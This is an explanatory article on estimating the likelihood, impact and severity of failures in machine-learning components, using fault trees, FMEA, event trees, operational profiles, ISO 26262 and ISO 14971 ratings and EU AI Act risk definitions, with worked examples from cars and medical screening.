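# Estimating the likelihood, impact and severity of failures in machine-learning systems

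## Risk, causal analysis and learned components

Causal safety analysis is the part of safety engineering that traces how a fault or a wrong output inside a system can lead to people being harmed, and estimates how likely each path is and how bad its outcome would be. Its main methods were developed in American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that, at the start of the Apollo project, the calculated probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely was so low that it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

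Machine learning adds a new kind of part to these analyses, the *learned component*. This is a part of a system whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing as rules, together with any associated processing. A typical example is the software in a car that locates pedestrians in camera images. To estimate the risk of the whole car, an analyst needs to know how often that software will miss a pedestrian, but the usual methods for estimating how often a pump or valve will fail do not work for it.

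### Hazard, failure and risk

A *failure* occurs when a component or system does not meet its requirements under the stated conditions. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car not having detected a pedestrian ahead. Harm does not always follow, since the pedestrian may still step back. A detector can fail without creating a hazard, for instance by missing someone who is walking away from the road. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that "failure condition" in civil aviation means much the same as "hazard" in other industries.

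*Likelihood* is how often engineers expect a failure or a harm, expressed as a probability per stated occasion or as a rate per hour, mile or year. The occasion needs stating because a detector that fails once in a thousand images fails far more often than one that fails once in a thousand journeys. Safety engineers use *demand* to mean one occasion when the system must perform its function, here when a pedestrian appears in the car's path.

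*Severity* is how bad one occurrence is for those it harms. *Impact* is the total consequence of a failure, combining its severity with how many people it reaches and for how long. A flaw that bruises one person per car has a larger impact in a hundred thousand cars than in one, but the same severity. Many writers use "impact" for severity alone.

*Risk* combines likelihood and severity. Training slides from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, list both as necessary parts. Kang's *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, a university lecture on machine learning in production, gives the common shorthand of likelihood times impact. Multiplying the two makes risks easy to rank but discards information. An accident that kills one person every year scores the same as one that kills a hundred people once a century, though few regulators or passengers would regard them as the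 same.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a sequence in which engineers identify hazards and their causes, assess how likely and how serious each hazard is, and only then design safeguards. The first two steps rely on a small set of diagrams and tables.

### Three analyses of one camera

For example, a car might have a driver, brakes, a radar, a forward camera and a learned component for detecting pedestrians in the camera's images. The car brakes automatically if either the camera channel or the radar reports a pedestrian in its path. The driver can also brake.

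*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with a system's components. The analyst makes a table listing each component, every way it can fail, and how each failure would affect the system. For a learned component that detects pedestrians, one row might describe a missed pedestrian, where the camera channel gives no signal to brake and the radar and driver remain as safeguards. Another row might describe a false detection, where the car brakes sharply and a following car could collide with it. Practitioners often add numerical scores to each row.

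Stamatelatos and colleagues show how the table can refine a probability estimate. Two amplifiers work in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If every component failure is assumed to bring the system down, the two probabilities add up to 2 in 1,000, which is the crudest estimate. The FMEA separates the failures by type. Some 90 per cent of amplifier failures are "open" failures, which the other amplifier can cover. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, which always disable the system, and the analyst cautiously treats the remaining 5 per cent as equally bad. Only a tenth of the failures are then counted as disabling the system on their own, and the estimate drops to 2 in 10,000. However, an FMEA considers one fault at a time, so neither the row for the camera nor the row for the radar shows what happens when both miss the same person.

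To build a *fault tree*, an analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, here "the car strikes a pedestrian in its path", and works down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. In this simplified car, the top event happens if the brakes fail, OR if the camera channel misses the pedestrian AND the radar misses the pedestrian AND the driver does not brake in time. A *minimal cut set* is a set of events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the brake failure alone and the other three events together. A cut set with a single member is a weak point because that one failure is enough to cause the accident.

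Suppose, for illustration, that on each demand the brakes fail with probability 1 in 10 million, the camera channel misses the pedestrian with probability 1 in 1,000, the radar misses with probability 1 in 100, and the driver reacts too late 3 times in 10. If the last three failures are independent, their joint probability is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 in a million. Adding the probability of brake failure gives about 3.1 in a million. Fog that hides the pedestrian from both the camera and the driver would make their failures dependent and the true probability higher.

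The tree covers only what leads to its own top event. The false alarm that causes a rear-end collision appears in the FMEA but not in this tree, so the analyst would have to draw a second tree for it. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a tree also leaves out any cause the analyst did not think realistic, so it may be incomplete even if it looks tidy.

An *event tree* runs forward in time from a single initiating event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Event tree*, a glossary entry, describes the reactor version: after the initiating event the diagram branches according to whether each responding system succeeds or fails, until every sequence ends in safe recovery or core damage. For the car, let the initiating event be a miss by the camera channel, and leave brake failure aside. The radar detects the pedestrian with probability 0.99 and the story ends well. If it does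 not, the driver brakes in time with probability 0.7. The three outcomes therefore have these probabilities:

| After the camera channel misses the pedestrian | Probability |
|---|---|
| Radar detects the pedestrian, car brakes | 0.99 |
| Radar misses, driver brakes in time | 0.007 |
| Radar misses, driver too late, collision | 0.003 |

The outcome probabilities sum to one, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* recommends checking to catch arithmetic errors. Each branch probability is conditional on the branches before it, so 0.7 must describe drivers when camera and radar have both missed someone, and people may well see badly in those situations too. Multiplying 0.003 by the 1 in 1,000 chance of the initial miss gives the same 3 in a million as the fault tree. The event tree is particularly useful at its right-hand end, where the analyst can attach a severity to each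 outcome and split "collision" further by speed.

This arithmetic depends on the numbers at the bottom of the fault tree. The rule in the NRC's *Fault tree* is to stop subdividing at the level where failure-rate data exist for the part or human action. Manufacturers of brakes and radar hardware have such data, but the 1 in 1,000 figure for the learned component is not based on comparable data.

### Random and systematic failure

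Safety standards distinguish two kinds of failure. According to the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety, *random hardware failures* come from physical faults such as wear and tear and occur at unpredictable times. Across many units, however, the failure rate is fairly regular. If twelve of a thousand identical radar units break down in a year, about twelve of the next thousand will probably break down over the same length of time.

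*Systematic failures* come from mistakes in specification or design. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definitions in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard defines a systematic failure as one that is deterministically related to its cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors. Installing a new copy does not help, because every copy has the same flaw. The standard covers both kinds of failure in hardware but only systematic failures in software.

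For that reason, existing safety standards set no probability targets for software, as Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Aviation guidelines likewise deliberately avoid the notion of a software failure probability, Pai writes, and call for a more rigorous development process where failure would be more severe. The same rule seems to apply to a trained model that no longer learns in use, because it returns the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it is given exactly the same image.

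### Why a deterministic model has a failure probability

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes an assessor's uncertainty about which inputs trigger a fixed program's faults from uncertainty about which inputs the program will receive. More study could in principle identify the inputs that trigger faults, but which inputs arrive remains a matter of chance however well anyone understands the code.

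Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the next demand presents input *x*, and let *F*(*x*) equal 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x)$$

The sum, taken over all possible inputs, adds up the probabilities of those on which the model fails. The probabilities *P*(*x*) together form the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of demand and condition occurs in real use. The *failure criterion* is the rule that determines whether *F*(*x*) is 1 or 0.

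A failure probability depends on both the model and how it is used. Suppose the pedestrian detector could meet only four scenes: a pedestrian in daylight (probability 0.90), at dusk (0.07), at night (0.025), and at night pushing a bicycle (0.005). If it handles the first three correctly and always misses the fourth, its failure probability is 0.005 per demand. In a town where the fourth scene is four times as common, the same software would have a failure probability of 0.02 per demand.

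The formula also applies to ordinary deterministic programs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) defines their reliability over a distribution of inputs that reflects operational use. Zhao illustrates the consequence with an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. A count of bugs, or of images that a detector gets wrong, is therefore a poor measure of risk unless each one is weighted by how often its input occurs.

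Many language model services pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. For these services, *F*(*x*) becomes the probability of failing on that prompt, and the sum is calculated as before.

Although ordinary software also fits the formula, a difference of degree can justify the standards in leaving it out and the newer proposals in including learned components. Developers of conventional safety software hope to find and remove nearly every fault that matters. Kläs and colleagues argue that some systematic faults will very probably remain in a learned component, and that good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will cause failures. They add that whether a whole safety function meets its target depends on the failures that actually occur, whatever their origin. Pai applies this reasoning to an aircraft system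 that warns pilots when a camera detects a No Entry sign beside a taxiway. His fault tree includes "insufficient performance" of the learned detector as an event with its own probability, alongside random hardware failure, but leaves out errors in the conventional software, as recommended practice requires. He acknowledges that including the detector's performance departs from convention.

### From training to hazard

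The formula gives a total and is silent about causes. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, supplies the missing steps by adapting an older account of dependability, in which a fault puts a system into an erroneous state and the erroneous state leads to a failure. Burton's version for learned components runs as follows:

1. Some limitation in the training data or the model's design leaves a weakness in the trained model, which Burton calls an *insufficiency*.
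2. In use, an input arrives that exposes the weakness. This is the *triggering condition*.
3. The model produces a wrong output.
4. Later processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with another sensor, does not correct the output well enough, and the system can take an unsafe action.

The National Academies illustrate the first step with a system trained to tell bears from dogs, which turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. This weakness does no damage as long as the bears appear in snow and the dogs do not. A dog in snow is the triggering condition. For the pedestrian detector, the weakness might come from a training set with few people pushing bicycles, and the triggering condition might be a person pushing a bicycle at night.

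The fourth step shows why a component's error rate differs from its hazard rate. Kläs and colleagues describe a stop-sign detector that contributes to danger when it reports with confidence that there is no sign, although there is one. Reporting a nonexistent sign is a different kind of error, as is missing a sign but flagging the result as uncertain to the rest of the car. Even a confident miss may do no harm if the car has another source of information about the junction. The probability of the hazard is the probability of a dangerous wrong output multiplied by the probability that nothing downstream stops it, given that output.

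Burton loosely bases the analysis on a *bow-tie diagram*, which shows the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. Engineers can intervene on either side, by removing causes during development or catching errors during operation. The table below adapts part of Burton's FMEA-style analysis of a pedestrian detector.

| Wrong output | Weakness in the model | Measure during development | Measure during operation |
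|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Generalises poorly to new scenes | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | Small changes to the image alter the result | Training on deliberately disturbed images | Certificates that bound the effect of small changes |
| False alarm | Generalises poorly to new scenes | None listed | Detection of inputs unlike the training data |
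| Wrong class of object | Confidence scores do not match real accuracy | Rescaling of the scores | None listed |

Where no measure exists during operation, safety depends on measures taken during development, and vice versa. Burton's model assumes that developers trained the machine-learning model beforehand on labelled examples, and it leaves faults in the hardware and software that run the machine-learning model to the older standards. It also provides no numbers. Burton warns that for driving nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*) in the formula, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road.

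Several features of learned components make that approximation difficult. Training examples take the place of a written specification and are always incomplete, so it can be unclear what counts as a failure. Software does not wear out, and engineers have no breakdown statistics to draw on. The possible inputs are too varied to enumerate, so engineers cannot compute the sum directly. Failures cluster in unusual situations and in runs of consecutive images. Developers often retrain and replace models, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

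## Defining the failure and rating its severity and impact

The same pedestrian detector can have a failure rate of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, depending on what the analyst counts. A usable definition specifies the event, the unit of counting, the conditions of use and the failure criterion. For example, the car's camera channel might be said to fail if it gives no signal in time for the car to stop for a pedestrian in its path, in daylight on urban roads at up to 50 km/h. Its failure rate could then be given as 1 in every 1,000 such encounters.

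### Counting occasions

Suppose a car's camera takes 30 images a second and a pedestrian stays in view for three seconds. A detector that misses the person in nine of the 90 images has a miss rate of 10 per cent per image. If the nine misses are scattered, the car probably still brakes in time and the encounter is a success. If they come in a row just as the person steps off the kerb, the car may lose 0.3 seconds of braking. An analyst therefore needs to know how the misses cluster to convert a miss rate per image into a failure rate per encounter.

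The number of occasions matters too. If a harm has probability *p* per interaction, the expected number of harms in *N* interactions is *pN*, whether or not the interactions influence one another. A harm with a probability of one in a million should therefore occur about 1,000 times in a billion interactions. The probability of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, provided the interactions are independent. For *p* = 1 in a million:

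| Unit | Interactions | Expected harms | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interaction | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| One person's year, at ten a day | 3,650 | 0.00365 | 0.36% |
| One day of a service with a million interactions | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| A large service over a longer period | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

Every row describes the same system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the choice between such rows can change how the law treats a product. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, and sorts systems into prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk, but it does not define the event to which the probability refers. A social-media platform whose posts slightly worsen readers' moods looks low-risk if the event is harm from one post. If the event is harm to someone during a year,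 the small effects accumulate over many posts and readers, and the platform can look high-risk.

The ambiguity matters in practice because providers do part of the classification themselves. A provider whose system falls within one of the Act's listed high-risk uses can argue that it poses no significant risk and so escape the stricter duties. Gasiola and colleagues call exploiting such choices "risk hacking". They also describe a cruder version, in which a provider equates probability with the frequency observed so far. A provider that has collected little data and seen no harm would then report a probability of zero and have a reason not to collect more. They advise requiring estimates under several interpretations.

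For a machine that runs continuously, the natural unit depends on the situation. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, distinguishes two cases. A car cutting in ahead is a brief event, so the analyst multiplies the rate of cut-ins by the probability of a wrong reaction to each. Following a lorry lasts for minutes, so the analyst multiplies the share of driving time spent following by the rate of wrong behaviour during that time. With invented numbers, one cut-in every two hours and a missed reaction to 1 in 100,000 of them gives 5 dangerous events per million hours of driving. Following lorries for 30 per cent of the time, with 10 braking errors per million hours of following, gives 3. Both results are per hour of driving, so they can be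 added.

Conversations have less obvious boundaries. Zhao gives an example for a language model that answers customers' billing questions. The operator may accept a specified version of the service only if the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher, per billing-dispute conversation, is below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5 per cent. The bound is calculated from test data by a method that, over many repeated tests, would give a value at or above the true failure probability 95 per cent of the time.

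In this claim, a conversation starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an answer, is transferred to a human, gives up or reaches the length limit. The rubric has to state how each ending counts, because otherwise an operator could lower the reported failure rate by dropping abandoned conversations from the total. Materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details and false reports that the dispute is resolved meet the severity threshold, but an awkward phrase does not. In Zhao's example, the tests give an estimated failure probability of 1.8 per cent with an upper bound of 2.9 per cent, so the operator does not accept the service, although the true probability may well be under 2.5 per cent.

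### Errors in judging the outcome

Once the failure criterion is written, a person or an automated system has to apply it to thousands of outputs. In a braking test, a sensor that registers contact can do this. For a medical summary or a chatbot's advice, a human rater or another language model usually does it, and both make mistakes.

Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable outputs that the judge wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate *m* is then

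$$m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

In an invented case with *p* = 1 per cent, *s* = 80 per cent and *f* = 2 per cent, the measured rate is 0.8 + 1.98, or about 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. Most of the recorded failures are false alarms, because acceptable outputs outnumber failures 99 to 1. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), which recovers the 1 per cent, but only if the analyst knows *s* and *f* for this kind of output. Analysts usually estimate both by having experts audit a sample. If *f* were 1 per cent and the analyst believed it was 2, the corrected estimate would be slightly below zero. A judge accurate enough to compare two chatbots may therefore be useless for measuring how often a rare failure occurs.

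The handling of disputed cases can also change the measured failure rate. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in language-model replies, had 525 pairs of prompt and reply, and the raters disagreed about 143 of them. Among the pairs they agreed on, 17.5 per cent were judged harmful. A further rater settled the disputes and judged 57 of the 143 harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6 per cent. The disputed replies were judged harmful more than twice as often as the agreed ones, so discarding them would have made the models look safer.

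Raters can also disagree when they judge physical systems. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification* (2025), three people judged activations of an automatic emergency brake, and all three gave the same rating for just over two-thirds of them. They saw overhead replays that showed the vehicles as boxes, but not the camera view, and the paper suggests that more context would have helped.

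Detailed written definitions can make judges more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three language models on conversations about non-violent crime. The humans were not unanimous on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. Some human errors came from filing a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of applying the given definition. Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy, because models trained on similar text may share a bias and, as Zhao notes, agreement between judges cannot reveal it. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (early 2025), which used older models, found that people marked more outputs as harmful than the automated judges did.

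### Severity classes for aircraft and cars

After deciding what counts as a failure, the analyst rates how bad it would be. Certification guidance for large aircraft uses these classes, together with one for failures that have no effect on safety:

| Class | Typical effect of the failure condition |
|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers |
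| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of occupants |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |

The severity classes describe effects on the whole aircraft, so a learned component has no class until someone traces how its errors affect it. Regulators then set a tolerable failure rate for each class. In the lower classes, a reduced safety margin also counts as an effect, so a failure that doubles the pilots' workload is major even if they cope.

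The harm from a vehicle malfunction depends heavily on whether the driver can prevent it, so the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has engineers rate each hazardous event on controllability as well as severity and exposure. *Severity* is how serious an injury the event could cause. *Exposure* is how often the car is in a driving situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* is how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm.

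| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | 1–10% of operating time | Under 90% avoid harm |
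| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | – |

Engineers then look up the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) in a table. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reproduces a version of it. The levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding. A rating of "quality management" (QM) falls below A and means ordinary quality control is enough. If no rating is zero, adding the three ratings reproduces all 36 cells of the table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

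If the pedestrian detector misses someone on an urban road, the outcome could be fatal (S3), the car spends much of its time on such roads (E4), and an inattentive driver may well not react (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. If at least 90 per cent of drivers would brake in time, the controllability rating drops to C2 and the level to C. The analyst assumes the detector fails rather than estimating how likely that is, and the resulting level determines how much work developers must do to prevent the failure.

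A deadly event can get a low rating if the situation is rare. For a potentially fatal event (S3) in a very rare situation (E1) that 90 per cent of drivers could control (C2), the ratings add up to 6, which is QM. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports this problem for emergency manoeuvres, where exposure to the relevant crash scenarios was so low that some fell into QM and the integrity levels could not determine the safety goal.

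The factors correspond to probabilities that engineers could in principle measure. Werling and colleagues calculate the rate of injury in a brief scenario as

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times p_{\text{behaviour}} \times p_{\text{collision}} \times p_{\text{injury}}$$

The rate of the scenario maps to exposure, the probability of a collision to controllability, and the probability of injury to severity. Developers have to limit the remaining factor, the probability of the wrong behaviour. In a lane-keeping system, for example, a driver cannot control a violent steering error even with both hands on the wheel, and the error needs an ASIL D safeguard, which can be a simple limit on steering force. A mild drift within that limit is easy to correct and is usually rated QM.

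This argument fails without a driver, because every error the driver would have caught now adds directly to the collision term. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes supporting the controllability rating with records from fault-injection tests and studies of human observers, so that a reviewer can trace the rating to evidence. It leaves the severity and exposure ratings unchanged.

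Assigning these ratings takes expertise that is hard to automate. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for this task, measured how well language models reproduced the reference integrity levels. The best configuration, using GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally. A crude set of fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 model configurations.

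### From a missed lesion to harm

The failure of a medical device rarely injures anyone immediately, so ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for these devices, splits the probability of harm into two factors. *P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, in which a person is exposed to danger. *P*₂ is the probability that this situation leads to harm. The analyst multiplies them to get the probability of harm, then considers it alongside the severity of the harm.

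Consider software that marks suspected cancers on screening scans before a radiologist reads them. All the numbers below are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the steps needed to reach it | Per 100,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a cancer visible on the scan | 0.008 | 800 |
| The software misses it | 0.10 | 80 |
| The radiologist misses it too | 0.25 | 20 |
| The delay leads to heavier treatment, but not death | 0.30 | 6 |
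| The delay leads to death | 0.10 | 2 |

The hazardous situation is a patient with cancer going home without a diagnosis. Its probability, *P*₁, is 0.008 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 2 in 10,000 scans. The last two rows are alternative outcomes of that situation, so *P*₂ is 0.40 for any harm and 0.10 for death. Of the 20 patients whose cancer both readers miss, 12 come to no lasting harm, perhaps because the tumour grows slowly. The hazardous situation arises in 0.02 per cent of scans but in 2.5 per cent of patients with cancer, so the choice of unit again affects how common it seems.

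Separating *P*₁ from *P*₂ is useful because different people hold the evidence for each. Reader studies can supply *P*₁, while *P*₂ comes from years of clinical follow-up. A new version of the software can change both. A retrained model might miss fewer cancers overall but more of the aggressive ones, which would raise *P*₂ for the patients it still misses. A developer who reuses the old *P*₂ would overlook this increase.

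The analyst also has to decide how to rate a situation with several possible outcomes. One approach is to take the *worst credible outcome*, here death, and assign it to all 20 patients. This overstates the deaths tenfold, but it doesn't require *P*₂ and is reasonable before follow-up data exist. The problem is that "credible" can be read too loosely. An analyst can imagine nearly any wrong answer from a medical chatbot leading to a death, and if every error is put in the top class, the scale no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

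Keeping the whole distribution of outcomes avoids this but requires data for each outcome. Averaging those outcomes can mislead, since two deaths and 18 milder outcomes might average out as "moderate", which describes neither group. Reporting a separate rate for each level is safer. Werling and colleagues do this cumulatively, for "light or higher", "severe or higher" and "fatal". They prefer "or higher" because the probability of a light injury alone eventually falls as crashes get faster and severe injuries replace light ones, whereas the cumulative probability keeps rising.

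Severity levels need descriptions that raters can apply. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the World Health Organization's classes of none, mild, moderate, severe and death to rate wrong treatment steps that a language model might repeat from a doctor's notes. "Severe" includes symptoms that call for life-saving or other major intervention. "Death" means the incident probably caused a death or brought it forward in the short term.

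### From impact speed to injury

Road safety has an unusually good way to obtain a distribution of outcomes. Researchers collect real crashes, record the speed and the injuries, and fit a curve that gives the probability of injury at each speed. The curve is usually logistic, an S-shape that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near certainty:

$$P(\text{injury}\mid v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bv)}}$$

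Here *v* is the speed, and the data determine *a* and *b*. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) derived such curves from a German crash database. For a cyclist hit by a car, the probability of severe or fatal injury is above 20 per cent at 20 km/h and almost 80 per cent at 60 km/h. If we round these to 20 and 80 per cent, a logistic curve through both points passes 50 per cent at 40 km/h.

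The curve lets an analyst rate a late detection as well as a missed one. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and has just enough room to stop before reaching a cyclist. If the detector responds half a second late, the car hits the cyclist at about 38 km/h, and the rough curve gives a probability of severe or fatal injury of nearly one half. If it responds a full second late, the car hits the cyclist before it starts braking, and the probability is about two-thirds. An analyst using a pass-or-fail criterion would record both cases as the same failure.

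*Will it stop?* (2026), a comparison of emergency braking in commercial passenger cars, combines such a curve with test results. It multiplies the probability that braking fails at a given approach speed by the probability of injury at that speed. For example, with invented failure rates of 1 per cent at 20 km/h and 5 per cent at 60 km/h, and injury probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent, the risk of injury is 0.2 per cent at the lower speed and 4 per cent at the higher. The risk therefore rises twentyfold, while the failure rate rises fivefold. The paper treats its result as counterfactual because it assumes a collision at the full approach speed.

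The severity of injuries depends on more than speed. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) explains that, for people inside vehicles, researchers often use each vehicle's change in speed during the crash because it accounts for mass. If a one-tonne car and a nine-tonne lorry collide head-on at a closing speed of 60 km/h and stay together, the car's speed changes by 54 km/h and the lorry's by 6 km/h. For pedestrians, the review *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) cites records of 2,127 collisions in which the risk of death depended strongly on impact speed, but it also lists effects of steering angle on head injuries. A risk curve fitted to one country's cars and crashes may be inaccurate elsewhere.

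### Context, unequal errors and copies

Such curves exist because impact speed predicts injury. The output of a learned component is often a much weaker predictor of harm, because the harm depends on the situation. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) therefore rates each hazard of a driverless depot vehicle separately by speed and by whether people can walk freely in the area. It treats a collision below 10 mph as low-impact and one at 25 mph as potentially life-threatening. This is feasible for one vehicle in one depot, but the developer of a general-purpose language model does not know whether someone will use a wrong unit conversion in a recipe or to set an infusion pump.

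Common measures of performance do not account for severity. *Accuracy*, for example, is the share of outputs that are correct, so every error counts the same. Suppose two models each classify 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. Model A misses 10 cancers and raises 90 false alarms. Model B misses 40 and raises 60 false alarms. Both are 99 per cent accurate, but B misses four times as many cancers.

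Weighting the errors solves this easy case, since A wins as long as a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm. Comparing A with model C is harder. C misses 5 cancers, raises 400 false alarms and is only about 96 per cent accurate. It is better than A if a missed cancer is worse than 62 false alarms, and worse otherwise. Someone has to decide how many false alarms a missed cancer counts for, and a severity scale from "minor" to "critical" does not provide that number. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) makes the same point about incident data, where severity labels rank harms but do not justify treating the levels as equally spaced. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a risk framework, avoids the problem by using only the order of severity among affected groups. This makes its results easier to defend but does not settle a choice like the one between A and C.

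Severity also doesn't measure how many people a flaw reaches. A pharmacist who gives 50 answers a day and gets a dose wrong once in 100,000 answers makes one such mistake in about eight years of work. A language-model service with the same error rate and 10 million relevant conversations a day makes 100 mistakes daily. If the operator takes a month to notice, about 3,000 people have received a wrong dose. The two cases have the same severity and likelihood per answer, and differ only in impact. An estimate of impact should therefore include the time until someone detects and fixes the flaw.

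A regulator can combine severity and probability in more than one way. Gasiola and colleagues start with *expected risk*, the product of probability and severity, summed over all events. Suppose, with invented units, that system X causes a harm of size 1,000,000 with probability one in a billion, and system Y causes a harm of size 1 with probability one in a hundred. Y then has ten times the expected risk of X, and a regulator using this rule alone would exempt X from regulation before Y. Under a *severity-first* rule, the regulator first selects every system whose possible harm exceeds a threshold, then examines probability only for those systems.

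They argue that the EU AI Act implies the severity-first rule. For example, its ban on police using live facial recognition and similar identification in public places applies whatever the probability of harm, although it has exceptions. This is a legal interpretation, and they note that the European Commission has published no method of calculation. A severity-first rule saves effort, since severe harms are often too rare for anyone to measure their probability. It also makes the classification depend almost entirely on the severity rating.

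### Harms without a common unit

Medicine has widely used scales for rating injuries, but there is no equivalent for discrimination, loss of privacy or bad advice. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a privacy violation may leave no visible trace, and that the same property is worth different amounts to its owner and to the market. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on such harms. In one case, the European Commission had to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. But the Commission wrote in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in money.

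*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems at six companies. Many liked the structure of failure mode and effects analysis but had trouble with the steps that require a score. One said that a concern could be serious and yet "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Others asked whether they were supposed to rate harm to the company, the user or society. They also doubted that the method would work at all for a model with no defined application.

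Several schemes now try to cover all harms with one scale. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the severity of reported AI incidents. The results go into the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which scores ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses a version of these data that rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, giving each incident 30 ratings. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses fewer levels. It divides actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and classifies potential harm separately as a "hazard" or "serious hazard".

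In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a related five-level scale. Its "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and its "catastrophic" level starts at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion. These levels measure impact more than severity, since a single death is as bad for the person who dies at either level. If the human and financial thresholds at each level are treated as equivalent, one casualty equates to about $1 million at the "substantial" level, and one death to about $100,000 at the "catastrophic" level. Saeri and colleagues warn that outcomes listed at the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

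The incidents behind such ratings come mostly from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, mostly submitted by people who happened to read an article about them. Dramatic events are probably easier to find there than less visible harms, such as a thousand slightly unfair loan decisions. The ratings may help sort known cases, but they do not show how severe a typical failure is.

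### How far raters agree

If severity depends on judgement, two competent people should at least give similar ratings. Researchers have found widely varying levels of agreement, measured with statistics such as kappa and alpha, for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

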